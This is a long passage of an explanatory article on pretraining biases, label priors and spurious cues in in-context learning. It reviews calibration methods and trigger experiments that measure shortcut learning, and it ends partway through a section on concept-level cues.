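# How pretraining biases and prompt shortcuts interact in in-context learning

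## In-context learning and the two sources of bias

In-context learning is doing a task from examples given in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Ordinary few-shot learning also starts from a handful of labelled examples but adjusts the parameters to fit them, a contrast that *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) draws. A user who wants film reviews sorted by opinion can therefore skip training. The prompt holds a few sorted reviews and one unsorted review, and the model's next word is the answer. For example:

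| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| A superb lead performance, and flowers fill the final scene. | positive |
| A dull script and wooden acting. | negative |
| Warm and funny throughout, with flowers in every room. | positive |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative |
| Flowers in every frame, and not one convincing line of dialogue. | ? |

In practice the prompt is running text, with "Review:" before each input and "Sentiment:" before each label. Each of the first four rows is a demonstration, which consists of one input and its label. The last row is the test input. "Positive" and "negative" are the label words, the words or symbols that stand for the classes. "1" and "0" could be used instead.

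D stands for the demonstrations in their order, x for the test input and y for a label. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so it also gives p(y | D, x), the probability of label y given the demonstrations and the test input. The prediction is the label word with the highest probability. If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it, as in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023). The instructions and the template also affect this probability, although the notation omits them.

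Both positive reviews above mention flowers and neither negative review does. "Flowers" is therefore a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with a label in the demonstrations but does not define the task. Two rules, one based on the reviewer's opinion and the other on the presence of flowers, label all four demonstrations correctly. Nothing in D favours the first rule, so a model's tendency to use it must come from elsewhere. Feature bias is the tendency to rely on one feature over another when both fit the demonstrations equally well.

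The test review shows which rule the model follows, because it mentions flowers but is plainly negative. An anti-shortcut test consists of inputs like this one, which contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one the cue was paired with. Tang and colleagues built such tests by inserting a trigger *s* into the demonstrations that carry a chosen label *c*. A model can then learn from the prompt to predict *c* from either the meaning of the text or the trigger, and a model that uses the trigger will answer *c* whenever *s* appears.

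Small prompts make such accidents likely. In a prompt with two positive and two negative demonstrations, a feature that occurs in half of all reviews, whatever their sentiment, has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in both positive demonstrations and neither negative one. A review has many features (words, length, punctuation, subject), so among a hundred such independent features, about six would line up with "positive" by chance. With 32 demonstrations, half of them positive, the chance for any one feature falls to about 1 in 4.3 billion. But prompt space is limited, which Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, give as one reason the quality of the demonstrations matters so much.

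This failure is called shortcut learning, which *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) defines as the use of superficial but predictive correlations in place of the intended causal signal. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on test data that resemble its training data and badly where the correlation no longer holds. Earlier work on language looked mostly at training sets. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviewed models that use dataset artefacts to make predictions. In-context learning moves the problem into the prompt. The flower rule does not change the model's weights and disappears when the user deletes the demonstrations, but any preference the model had before reading them stays.

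### Measuring a preference in log-odds

Researchers can look for such a preference by giving the model an input with no content to classify. The probability the model then gives each label is the label prior. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two demonstrations, "Subpar acting." labeled Negative and "Beautiful film." labeled Positive, followed by "N/A" as the test input. GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased classifier would give each label 50%.

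Log-odds put this on a scale that is easier to add and subtract. The log-odds of two labels are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. They are 0 when the labels are equally likely, positive when the label in the numerator is more likely, and negative when the other label is. For GPT-3 and "N/A", the log-odds are ln(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48.

Calibration estimates the label prior and corrects the model's output probabilities for it. Zhao and colleagues divided each label's probability by the probability the model gave it for the empty input. With two labels, this is equivalent to subtracting 0.48 from the log-odds. A review that the model scores at 60% positive has log-odds of about 0.41. The subtraction lowers this to about −0.08, which changes the prediction to negative.

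The 0.48 figure reflects both GPT-3's training and the effect of the prompt, which already contained two demonstrations. According to the paper, different demonstrations, another order or another format would give a different value. Attempts to classify these biases also mix the two sources.

### Instinctive and acquired shortcuts

A 2024 survey, presented as the first on shortcut learning in in-context learning, divides shortcuts into two types. Instinctive shortcuts arise during training and are by definition independent of the demonstrations, while acquired shortcuts come from the demonstrations in the prompt. Below, an instinctive bias is a preference for certain labels, positions or features that the model has from training, and an acquired shortcut is a rule based on a spurious cue that the model picks up from the demonstrations.

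| Class | Subtype | What drives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instinctive | Vanilla-label bias | A standing preference for one label word, for instance a common word over a rare one |
| Instinctive | Context-label bias | The order of the demonstrations or the format of the prompt |
| Instinctive | Domain-label bias | The typical vocabulary of the task's texts, such as medical words that favour "sick" |
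| Instinctive | Reasoning bias | A remembered association in place of the steps a problem requires |
| Acquired | Lexicon | A word or phrase that accompanies one label ("flowers") |
| Acquired | Concept | A subject that accompanies one label, in whatever words |
| Acquired | Overlap | Words shared between two parts of an input |
| Acquired | Position | The place where a piece of information stands |
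| Acquired | Text style | A manner of writing, such as Shakespearean English |
| Acquired | Group dynamics | A pattern across the whole set of demonstrations, such as a majority label |

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) derives the three label biases from the three components of the prediction: the label name, the context and the input text. Each bias can shift the model's probabilities away from the true relation between text and label.

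The survey's definition of "instinctive" bias refers to training as a whole. This includes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, as well as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) examined three biases known from human decisions and found that they were stronger in instruction-tuned models, including Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

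Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether tuning creates these biases or brings out what pretraining left. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose published tuned versions had moved in opposite directions. On one measure of belief bias (letting the believability of a conclusion affect the judgement of an argument), which runs from −1 to 1, tuning had moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. The researchers then tuned each pretrained model on each of the two instruction datasets, with three random seeds, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases. The tuned models grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction dataset, which is evidence against the instruction data being the source of the biases. The same was true of versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned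 on two shared datasets.

So tuning can change the size of a visible bias and even its sign, while the overall pattern follows pretraining. The evidence covers framing, anchoring and similar effects in models that are small by present standards, and it may not carry over to label preferences in few-shot classification. It does give a reason to group pretraining and tuning together. Someone who prompts a finished chat model sees their combined effect and usually has no pretrained version to compare.

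### Where the division blurs

The survey classes context-label bias as an instinctive shortcut, but the bias fits that class poorly. Instinctive shortcuts are defined as independent of the demonstrations, whereas this bias is a sensitivity to their order. The effect is large. When Zhao and colleagues rearranged four fixed demonstrations for a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, accuracy on film reviews ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. The disposition to favour recent labels may come from training, with the prompt only triggering it, but that doesn't justify the classification, because the disposition to pick up any acquired shortcut, such as the flower rule, also comes from training.

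This choice affects how repeated labels are classified. Fei and colleagues explicitly include the effects of the majority label and the last label in the prompt in context-label bias. The survey classes order effects as instinctive but puts label imbalance under group dynamics, which it classes as acquired. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative. Under the survey's scheme, an instinctive preference for the recent label outweighed an acquired preference for the frequent one, although both are effects of the same four labels on the same prediction.

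Reasoning biases raise a similar difficulty, which the survey acknowledges. These shortcuts seem to rely on the demonstrations, but the survey puts them in the class that is supposed not to need demonstrations.

*Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the case that is hardest to classify. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had to sort news articles into world, sports, business and technology. The sets of demonstrations had the same labels in the same order and differed only in subject matter. One set leaned towards business throughout, even in articles with other labels, and another leaned towards sports. On a balanced test set, the average probability was 0.34 for "business" and 0.25 for "sports" after the business-leaning demonstrations, and 0.28 for "business" and 0.30 for "sports" after the sports-leaning ones.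 Label counts and label order cannot explain the change. The paper attributes it to pretraining associations activated by the content of the demonstrations, not to a new rule learned from how articles were paired with labels. The survey classifies this "demonstration shortcut" as instinctive, but it could equally be called a hybrid, because the prompt triggers associations that come from pretraining.

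*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, a model uses demonstrations to identify a task it already learned in training. In task learning, it uses them to pick up an input-label mapping it did not learn in training. Which label goes with which input matters for task learning, whereas pure task recognition depends only on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels.

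The flower rule depends on how inputs are paired with labels. If the labels are shuffled at random, "flowers" no longer reliably accompanies "positive". A preference for the word "positive" in a prompt with no demonstrations depends on neither the pairing nor the demonstrations. The effects of order, format and subject matter fall between these clear cases, because they need the demonstrations but can survive a shuffle. The effect of the majority label also belongs in this middle group, since shuffling doesn't change the label counts, but the survey calls it acquired.

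### The conjecture that one feeds the other

The survey also proposes a link between its two classes, stating as a belief that instinctive shortcuts may help models acquire shortcuts from demonstrations. It reports no experiment to test this and cites only the work of Pan and colleagues, who compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. That study contains no spurious cue and no anti-shortcut test. It supports the more modest premise that knowledge from training and information from the demonstrations both contribute to in-context learning, but it does not test whether a bias from training speeds up the learning of a shortcut from the demonstrations.

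The conjecture could mean that instinctive bias and the shortcut add together, or that the bias helps the model acquire the shortcut. Suppose that a model leans towards "positive" by 0.5 in log-odds before the flower cue has any effect, and that the cue, learned from the demonstrations, adds 1.0 towards whichever label it is paired with. If the two influences only add, a prompt that pairs flowers with "positive" brings the model to 1.5, and one that pairs them with "negative" brings it to −0.5. The shortcut looks stronger in the first prompt, although the model learned the cue equally well in both. If the bias helps the model acquire the shortcut, the cue itself adds more than 1.0 when it agrees with the existing lean, or reaches 1.0 after fewer demonstrations. A test that records only the final answers can easily mistake the first case for the second.

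Instinctive shortcuts arise before acquired ones, so researchers who test only for acquired shortcuts may measure both and attribute the total effect to the demonstrations. The paper therefore recommends studying the two classes separately and reducing or removing instinctive shortcuts before drawing conclusions. The findings it cites on the relative strength of the two disagree. In some, label relations from pretraining persist regardless of the number of demonstrations, while in others models follow documents in the prompt and make little use of what they already know.

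Pan and colleagues replaced the label words with symbols meant to be neutral, but found that even these were biased. For example, "0" tended to suggest the negative class. They therefore took a similar precaution, randomly reassigning symbols to classes for every prompt so that no symbol's bias could consistently favour the same class.

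## The model's preferences before any demonstration

Randomly reassigning symbols to classes stops the model's bias toward a symbol from favouring one class, but it doesn't show how large such biases are or where they come from. Measured biases in GPT-3 and GPT-J range from negligible to strong enough to decide most answers.

### Preferences for words, positions and subjects

Vanilla-label bias is a model's preference for a label word regardless of the input. Zhao and colleagues found a large one on DBPedia, a dataset of texts divided equally among 14 topics. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". They also found a correlation of 0.67 between how often each label name occurs on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it when the prompt held no demonstrations. The square of 0.67 is about 0.45, so word frequency would account for a little under half of the variation between labels,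 though this is a rough estimate because there are only 14 labels. GPT-3 showed the same tendency when completing factual statements, where it often answered "America" when the correct answer was a rarer name.

Context-label bias includes a preference for certain positions. In the fact-completion task with four demonstrations, GPT-3 repeated the answer from the fourth demonstration 16.1 percentage points more often than that answer was correct. For the answer from the first demonstration, the excess was 8.5 points. Models can also prefer certain positions when the prompt has no demonstrations. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which models favour the first or last option of a multiple-choice question.

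Domain-label bias is a model's tendency to associate a label with the subject matter of the input. To measure it, Fei and colleagues drew random words from a dataset of tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral" and asked GPT-J to classify them. Although the words expressed no opinion, GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. It showed no preference when the random English words came from outside the dataset, so the label word alone did not cause the bias. In log-odds, the preference for "hate" is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, six times GPT-3's 0.48 for the input "N/A" after two film reviews. GPT-J showed no comparable bias on film reviews.

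The researchers expressed the size of the effect as half the summed difference between the two sets of label probabilities:

bias = ½ Σ_y | p(y | random English words) − p(y | random words from the dataset) |

The value is 0 if the subject matter has no influence and 1 if it moves all the probability from one label to another. For the tweets it is about 0.45, assuming the random English words give each label a probability of exactly 0.5. On datasets with high values, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing, no matter which demonstrations were in the prompt.

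More demonstrations did not solve the problem. Fei and colleagues scored the models by Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes, so a model gains little by always predicting the same class. On three tweet datasets, GPT-J averaged 56.0 with no demonstrations, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. Among versions of GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, larger models did not reliably do better on such tasks either.

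### Word and task frequency in training

A language model learns to predict the next word of internet text, and a common word is more often the right prediction than a rare one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a model would therefore do better on common tasks and likely answers, even when a fixed procedure determines the answer regardless of its probability. They tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks.

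One of the tasks was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every shift, but some shifts are far more common on the web than others. Forum users hide spoilers and puzzle solutions with a shift of 13, and tutorials often use 1 and 3, according to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three shifts and below 3% on all others, according to Song and colleagues' summary.

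The comparison between shifts of 12 and 13 is the most informative. Decoding a shift of 13 takes no fewer steps, but that shift is over 100 times as common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This output is fluent, but only its first four words have the right lengths.

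The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. GPT-4's decoding accuracy was 51% when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When the task was to reverse a sequence of words, accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. The preference for "book" over "artist" fits this pattern, because a label word is also an answer the model has to produce. Domain-label bias has a related explanation. Fei and colleagues attribute it to associations between ordinary words and label names that occur together in the pretraining text.

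This evidence is correlational, since nobody trained another version of GPT-4 on text with more shift-12 ciphers for comparison. McCoy and colleagues also left instruction tuning out of their analysis because next-word prediction makes up much more of the training. Instruction tuning can't explain the label biases above, however, because GPT-J and the original GPT-3 never went through it.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, used ciphers to measure preferences in newer models. They gave each model random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. Since a random string hides no message, it favours no shift. Their analysis treats each answer as a sum:

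observed log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence from the input + noise

The log-odds compare each possible answer with one fixed reference answer. With random strings, the evidence term is zero, so the estimate of the prior is the average log-odds over all the strings, pulled slightly towards zero.

All three models had uneven priors. The two Gemma 3 models (1 and 4 billion parameters) concentrated on a few low shifts, and the larger one had a single dominant peak. The researchers suggest that this might reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. But the answers were numbers, so a general preference for small numbers would produce much the same result. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to high shifts.

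The same method applied to social questions shows a preference tied to subject matter. Cheng and colleagues used questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, that don't include enough information to answer, so "unknown" is correct. On questions about age, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and the Llama model both gave "unknown" a low probability. Gemma gave much more of the remaining probability to the stereotyped answer than to its opposite, a difference that the usual BBQ score did not fully capture.

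### The contribution of instruction tuning

Most models in use today have been instruction-tuned, which could add preferences to those from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction datasets between models and found that cognitive biases depended more on pretraining than on tuning. They grouped the models by pretrained model and by instruction data, then compared the groupings with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each model resembles its own group more than the other one. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014.

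All of these scores are low, so the groups overlap heavily. When the researchers compared the models scenario by scenario, instruction data also had a statistically significant effect (0.034, compared with 0.066 for pretraining). To save computation, they trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. This could have made the influence of tuning appear smaller than it is. The comparison of Llama2 and Mistral avoids this problem because their developers tuned all the weights.

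In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to create a bias by tuning OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for instance, had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The patterns were neutral in meaning, so any of them could express any of the facts.

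The tuned models nevertheless depended on the pattern. The 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version completed 94% of the facts correctly in their own pattern but only 40% in the pattern of another kind of fact. Replacing key words with antonyms but keeping the original pattern left accuracy at 93%. Replacing them with random words of the same parts of speech lowered it to 13%, so accuracy still depended on the sentence being fluent. Changing the pattern lowered the smallest model's accuracy by a similar amount, from 93% to 42%.

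This experiment shows that tuning can create a dependence on sentence form, at least when form and subject correlate perfectly in the data. The evidence for models already in use is weaker. The researchers tested several such models with sentiment prompts from FlanV2, an instruction dataset. For each input, they counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain otherwise. After they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on the in-domain templates and 48% on the cross-domain ones, while GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

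Part of that gap comes from the sorting, because a template that has already failed is likely to fail again after a small rewording, whatever the reason. Antonyms also lowered OLMo's in-domain accuracy to 46%, but accuracy should have stayed high if the model relied only on sentence form. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2.

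The two studies are compatible. Swapping one broad instruction dataset for another mostly preserves the biases from pretraining, but a narrow, consistent correlation in the tuning data can add a new one. Neither study measured label priors, so how much tuning contributes to them remains an open question.

### Calibration with a content-free input

If the label prior adds to the evidence, as in the sum that Cheng and colleagues use, removing the prior should leave the evidence. Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, divides each label's probability by its prior, read from a content-free input such as "N/A" in the same prompt, and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

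q(y | D, x) = [ p(y | D, x) / p(y | D, "N/A") ] / Σ_y′ [ p(y′ | D, x) / p(y′ | D, "N/A") ]

where y′ runs over all the labels. Suppose that a model leans towards "positive" and then reads a lukewarm review:

| | positive | negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" (the prior) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability for the review | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| After division | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| After rescaling | 0.44 | 0.56 |

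The prediction changes from positive to negative because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no content. With two labels, calibration is the same as moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to the prior, here 0.70. Zhao and colleagues show a prompt with which GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive at the 0.5 cut-off. The model had still ranked the reviews well, so a cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

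The researchers averaged the prior over three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a hidden word. Calibration raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30.0 percentage points and made it vary less between prompts. Calibration requires the label probabilities, so a user who sees only the model's text cannot apply it directly.

The correction is the same for every test input, so it cannot remove a spurious cue that affects only some of them. If the word "flowers" adds 1.0 to the log-odds of "positive", subtracting a constant from every review's log-odds still leaves reviews that mention flowers with that 1.0 advantage over the rest. Domain-context, batch and in-context calibration estimate the prior in other ways but have the same limitation.

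### Better estimates of the prior

Contextual calibration relies on "N/A" being neutral, but it often isn't. On sentiment tasks, Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" pushed its predictions towards "positive", as would happen if the model treated "N/A" as slightly negative. The method also misses domain-label bias, since "N/A" contains none of the words that trigger it. With no demonstrations, calibrating with "N/A" lowered average Macro-F1 on the three tweet datasets from 56.0 to 30.9 for GPT-J and from 51.5 to 36.2 for GPT-3.

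Domain-context calibration, their alternative, replaces "N/A" with random words from the unlabelled test texts. Each sequence is as long as the average text, and the prior is the average over 20 sequences:

prior(y) = (1/20) Σ_j p(y | D, random text j)

The division then works as before, so if random tweet words give "hate" a prior of 0.95, a real tweet must score above 0.95 to receive that label. The random sequences keep the domain's vocabulary but have no grammatical meaning, so they should give the model no legitimate reason to favour any class. Across 24 datasets, GPT-J's Macro-F1 rose by 20% on average, and on a subset of them GPT-3's rose by 18%. The largest gain, on tasks with strong domain-label bias, was 37%. The method also raised the average of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, from 58.5 to 71.9 on the tweet datasets, so instruction tuning had evidently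 not removed the bias.

Random words work less well when an input has two parts. In QNLI, a model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, observed that "N/A" in both places biases the estimate, and suggest that the model treats the identical strings as a match. Random words may form accidental relations of their own. Zhou and colleagues therefore took the prior from real test inputs, averaging the model's output over a batch of M of them:

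prior(y) = (1/M) Σ_i p(y | D, x_i)

This needs no extra runs of the model because the test inputs have to go through it anyway. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for strong results. The researchers compared the methods on 13 tasks with one demonstration per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, the smaller S and the larger L. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

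| Method | QNLI (S) | QQP (L) | 13-task average (S) | 13-task average (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 81.2 | 82.6 | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| Contextual | 56.9 | 81.2 | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context | 65.6 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| Prototypical | 69.8 | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.1 |
| Batch | 82.5 | 79.6 | 74.4 | 81.1 |

Prototypical calibration sorts the model's outputs into clusters, one per class, and can draw a curved boundary between them. It needed more than 500 unlabelled inputs to become stable and sometimes failed badly. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 90.0% to 64.4%.

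Batch calibration had the best average for both models but still made PaLM 2-L worse on three tasks, including QQP. The method treats any imbalance in the batch as bias, even when the imbalance is real. Suppose nine of ten reviews in a batch are truly positive, and the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.9 for each of those and 0.1 for the other. The average is 0.82, so another positive review, scored at 0.75, would be labelled negative. When some labelled data are available, Zhou and colleagues use them to choose how much of the prior to subtract, which raised the average for PaLM 2-S by a further percentage point.

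In-context calibration, proposed by Jang and colleagues, addresses the effect they found with the news articles, where business-leaning demonstrations pushed predictions towards "business" whatever their labels. Neither "N/A" nor random words from the test set need share that lean, so the researchers estimated the prior from the demonstrations themselves. They remove each of the K demonstrations in turn, hide its label and ask the model to classify its text using the rest. They then repeat this with the words of that text in random order. The prior is a weighted average:

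prior(y) = (1/K) Σ_i [ λ p(y | D without i, x_i) + (1 − λ) p(y | D without i, shuffled x_i) ]

The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiments. If the demonstrations lean towards business, "business" gets a high prior and the division lowers it. The method needs no test data, but needs at least two extra runs for every demonstration.

Jang and colleagues tested it on 27 datasets with GPT-style models of up to 20 billion parameters, and OPT and Llama2 models of up to 13 billion. Llama2's average F1 rose by 23% with the ordinary label words. When arbitrary number strings replaced the label words, so that the model had to learn the mapping from the prompt, the GPT-style models improved by 27%. For GPT-J, the researchers also varied the parts of the method:

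| Version | F1, ordinary labels | F1, number strings |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| "N/A" in place of the shuffled text | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Random test-set words in place of the shuffled text | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Intact and shuffled texts (λ = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Shuffled texts only (λ = 0) | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Intact texts only (λ = 1) | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Random test-set words give most of the gain, and shuffling adds nothing when the labels are number strings. In-context calibration also shares a weakness with the batch method, because it estimates the model's prior from texts with real content. If six demonstrations are positive and two are negative, a model that classifies all eight correctly gets a high estimated prior for "positive" even if it has no bias towards that label.

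## How a spurious cue in the demonstrations takes hold

Unlike a label prior, a shortcut based on a cue such as "flowers" forms only when the model reads the demonstrations. Naturally occurring cues are hard to study because nobody controls where they appear, so researchers plant artificial ones.

### The trigger experiment

Tang and colleagues studied six models: GPT-2 base and large, and four OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. All are small and old by present standards. The data were film reviews (SST2 and MR), product reviews (CR) and social media posts labelled as offensive or not (OLID). Each prompt contained four demonstrations. Because few-shot accuracy varies widely between prompts, they kept the ten prompts that did best on validation data and averaged the results.

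They began by choosing a trigger and a target label. The trigger was either a common word (the paper gives "water" in one place and "movie" in another) or the neutral sentence "This is a shortcut." Next, they added it to the end of every demonstration that had the target label and left the others alone. If the target label is "positive", each positive review in the prompt now ends with "This is a shortcut." and no negative review does. Finally, they built an anti-shortcut test by adding the same trigger to test inputs whose correct label was a different one. The result is a fall in accuracy:

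drop = accuracy(original demonstrations, original inputs) − accuracy(marked demonstrations, marked inputs)

On MR, the word trigger lowered GPT2-large's accuracy from 63.46% to 22.01%. With two labels, random guessing would score about 50%, so GPT2-large was systematically giving the wrong label. OPT-13B was much better at the task, scoring 96.03% on SST2 without a trigger, but the word trigger still lowered its accuracy by 20.63 points and the sentence trigger by 33.72. The sentence trigger lowered accuracy more than the word trigger in 21 of the 22 comparisons.

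The two terms of the formula differ in both the demonstrations and the inputs, and either change alone might lower accuracy, for instance if a stray sentence made a review harder to classify. Tang and colleagues therefore tested each change separately. Adding the trigger only to the demonstrations changed accuracy by less than 5 points, except that GPT2-large gained 6.44 points on SST2 with the sentence trigger. Adding it only to the test inputs changed accuracy by less than 4 points. So the large drops require the trigger in both places, as expected if the model has learned an association from the prompt.

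### Model size

The full results, given here as drops in percentage points, only partly support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts.

| Model | SST2 word | SST2 sentence | MR word | MR sentence | CR word | CR sentence | OLID word | OLID sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 0.21 | 4.10 | 0.89 | 8.19 | 2.03 | 42.52 | – | – |
| GPT2-large | 51.12 | 48.08 | 41.45 | 52.73 | 8.56 | 49.65 | – | – |
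| OPT-1.3B | 5.75 | 21.83 | 16.22 | 17.48 | 7.78 | 49.76 | 5.43 | 29.23 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.82 | 27.36 | 13.65 | 17.39 | 3.77 | 58.56 | 3.45 | 20.22 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.51 | 23.61 | 12.54 | 20.07 | 5.39 | 49.19 | 11.23 | 25.13 |
| OPT-13B | 20.63 | 33.72 | 15.57 | 31.15 | 24.39 | 34.58 | 15.17 | 32.18 |

The clearest evidence for the claim comes from the word trigger in GPT-2, where the average drop on the three review datasets rises from 1.04 points for the base model to 33.71 for the large one. But GPT2-base scored only 50% to 52% on these tasks without a trigger, so it had little ability to classify reviews for the word trigger to disrupt. It could still pick up a cue, since the sentence trigger lowered its score on CR from 52.38% to 9.86%.

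Among the OPT models, the average drop from the word trigger is 8.8, 5.4, 9.4 and 18.9 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Nearly all of the increase comes from the step to 13 billion parameters, and there is no increase on MR. The averages for the sentence trigger are nearly flat, at 29.6, 30.9, 29.5 and 32.9 points. On CR, the 13-billion model lost the least of the four, 34.58 points, while the 2.7-billion model lost 58.56. GPT2-large is smaller than all the OPT models but lost more than any of them on SST2 and MR.

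A larger drop also doesn't have to mean a worse result, because the larger models started higher. With the sentence trigger, OPT-13B still averaged 57.1% on the anti-shortcut tests, compared with 54.5% for OPT-1.3B. With the word trigger, OPT-13B averaged 71.1% and OPT-1.3B 75.3%. There is only one model of each size, so differences of a few points between neighbouring sizes mean little.

Tang and colleagues also report the size trend for information extraction, where the model has to copy a phrase out of the input. In a task that asked for the name of a film's director, they put a marker such as "##" on both sides of the director's name in the demonstrations and around an actor's name in the test inputs, to lure the model into answering with the actor. Performance drops were mostly smaller than in classification, perhaps because the marker had no fixed position. With a word as the marker,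 the drop grew from 16.33 points for the smaller GPT-2 model to 44.4 for the larger one. For OPT, it shrank from 15.60 points for the smallest model to 6.60 for the largest, which is the opposite of the trend the paper claims.

No known study has repeated the trigger experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent evidence is *Spurious Prompts* (2026), which searched for prompts unrelated to a task that still steer a model's answers. The effect was clearest in the Qwen family and appeared to grow with model size, though the 27-billion-parameter Qwen gave mixed results when the goal was to steer numerical answers below 10 or towards primes. Because the search selected prompts for their effect, the results are weak evidence of how readily a model picks up a cue that happens to be in its demonstrations.

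### What strengthens or weakens the cue

Tang and colleagues varied the trigger and the prompt, mostly on SST2 with the sentence trigger. The drop was largest when the trigger was at the end of the text, smaller when it was at the beginning, and smallest when its position was random. The end of the text is nearest the label, and the researchers connect the result with the bias toward recent information that Zhao and colleagues had found in GPT-3.

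The form of a short trigger mattered less. Common words, rare words, letter strings and symbols had broadly similar effects, although symbols did the most harm to GPT2-base, and rare words did slightly more harm than the others to the OPT models. Repeating a word two, four or eight times increased the drop.

A trigger such as "cf" or "This is a shortcut." rarely appears in real data, but writing style, like text length, can easily coincide with one label by accident. When the researchers used Biblical or Shakespearean English as the cue, accuracy on the anti-shortcut test again fell noticeably. This result matters more for ordinary prompts than the larger drops from inserted sentences.

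The researchers marked between one and four demonstrations in prompts with eight. Unexpectedly, marking one did more harm than marking four, even though with four the trigger accompanied every instance of the target label. The drop in performance also generally shrank as the prompt grew from two demonstrations to eight, even though longer prompts contained more marked examples. The drop was largest at four demonstrations for OPT-13B and at two for the other OPT models.

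Neither result fits a model that only counts how often the trigger and the label occur together. Tang and colleagues interpret the first as a remarkable ability to spot shortcuts, which explains why one example could be enough but not why three more should weaken the effect. A more ordinary explanation for the result with longer prompts is that each added demonstration also gives the model another example of the real task.

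Selecting demonstrations by their accuracy on normal validation data gave no protection against the trigger. The researchers sorted prompts into good, medium and bad, and the trigger still worked in the good ones. It also worked with four different templates. They had more success detecting the trigger by masking one word at a time and recording how the model's performance changed, a technique based on the explanation method LIME. The trigger stood out as unusually important. A single odd word is easier to detect this way than a style spread over the whole text.

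### Cues at the level of concepts

A cue may also be a subject, such as food, that texts mention in different words. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) give an example from restaurant reviews in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. If the demonstrations praise burgers and salsa, a model might associate food in general with "positive" and label a complaint about a Thai steak as positive, even though neither "Thai" nor "steak" appears in the demonstrations.

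The researchers had ChatGPT mark which reviews mentioned a given concept, except in one dataset that already had human annotations. They then measured how the concept affected accuracy for each label. For two labels, the measure is:

bias = Δ(positive) − Δ(negative)

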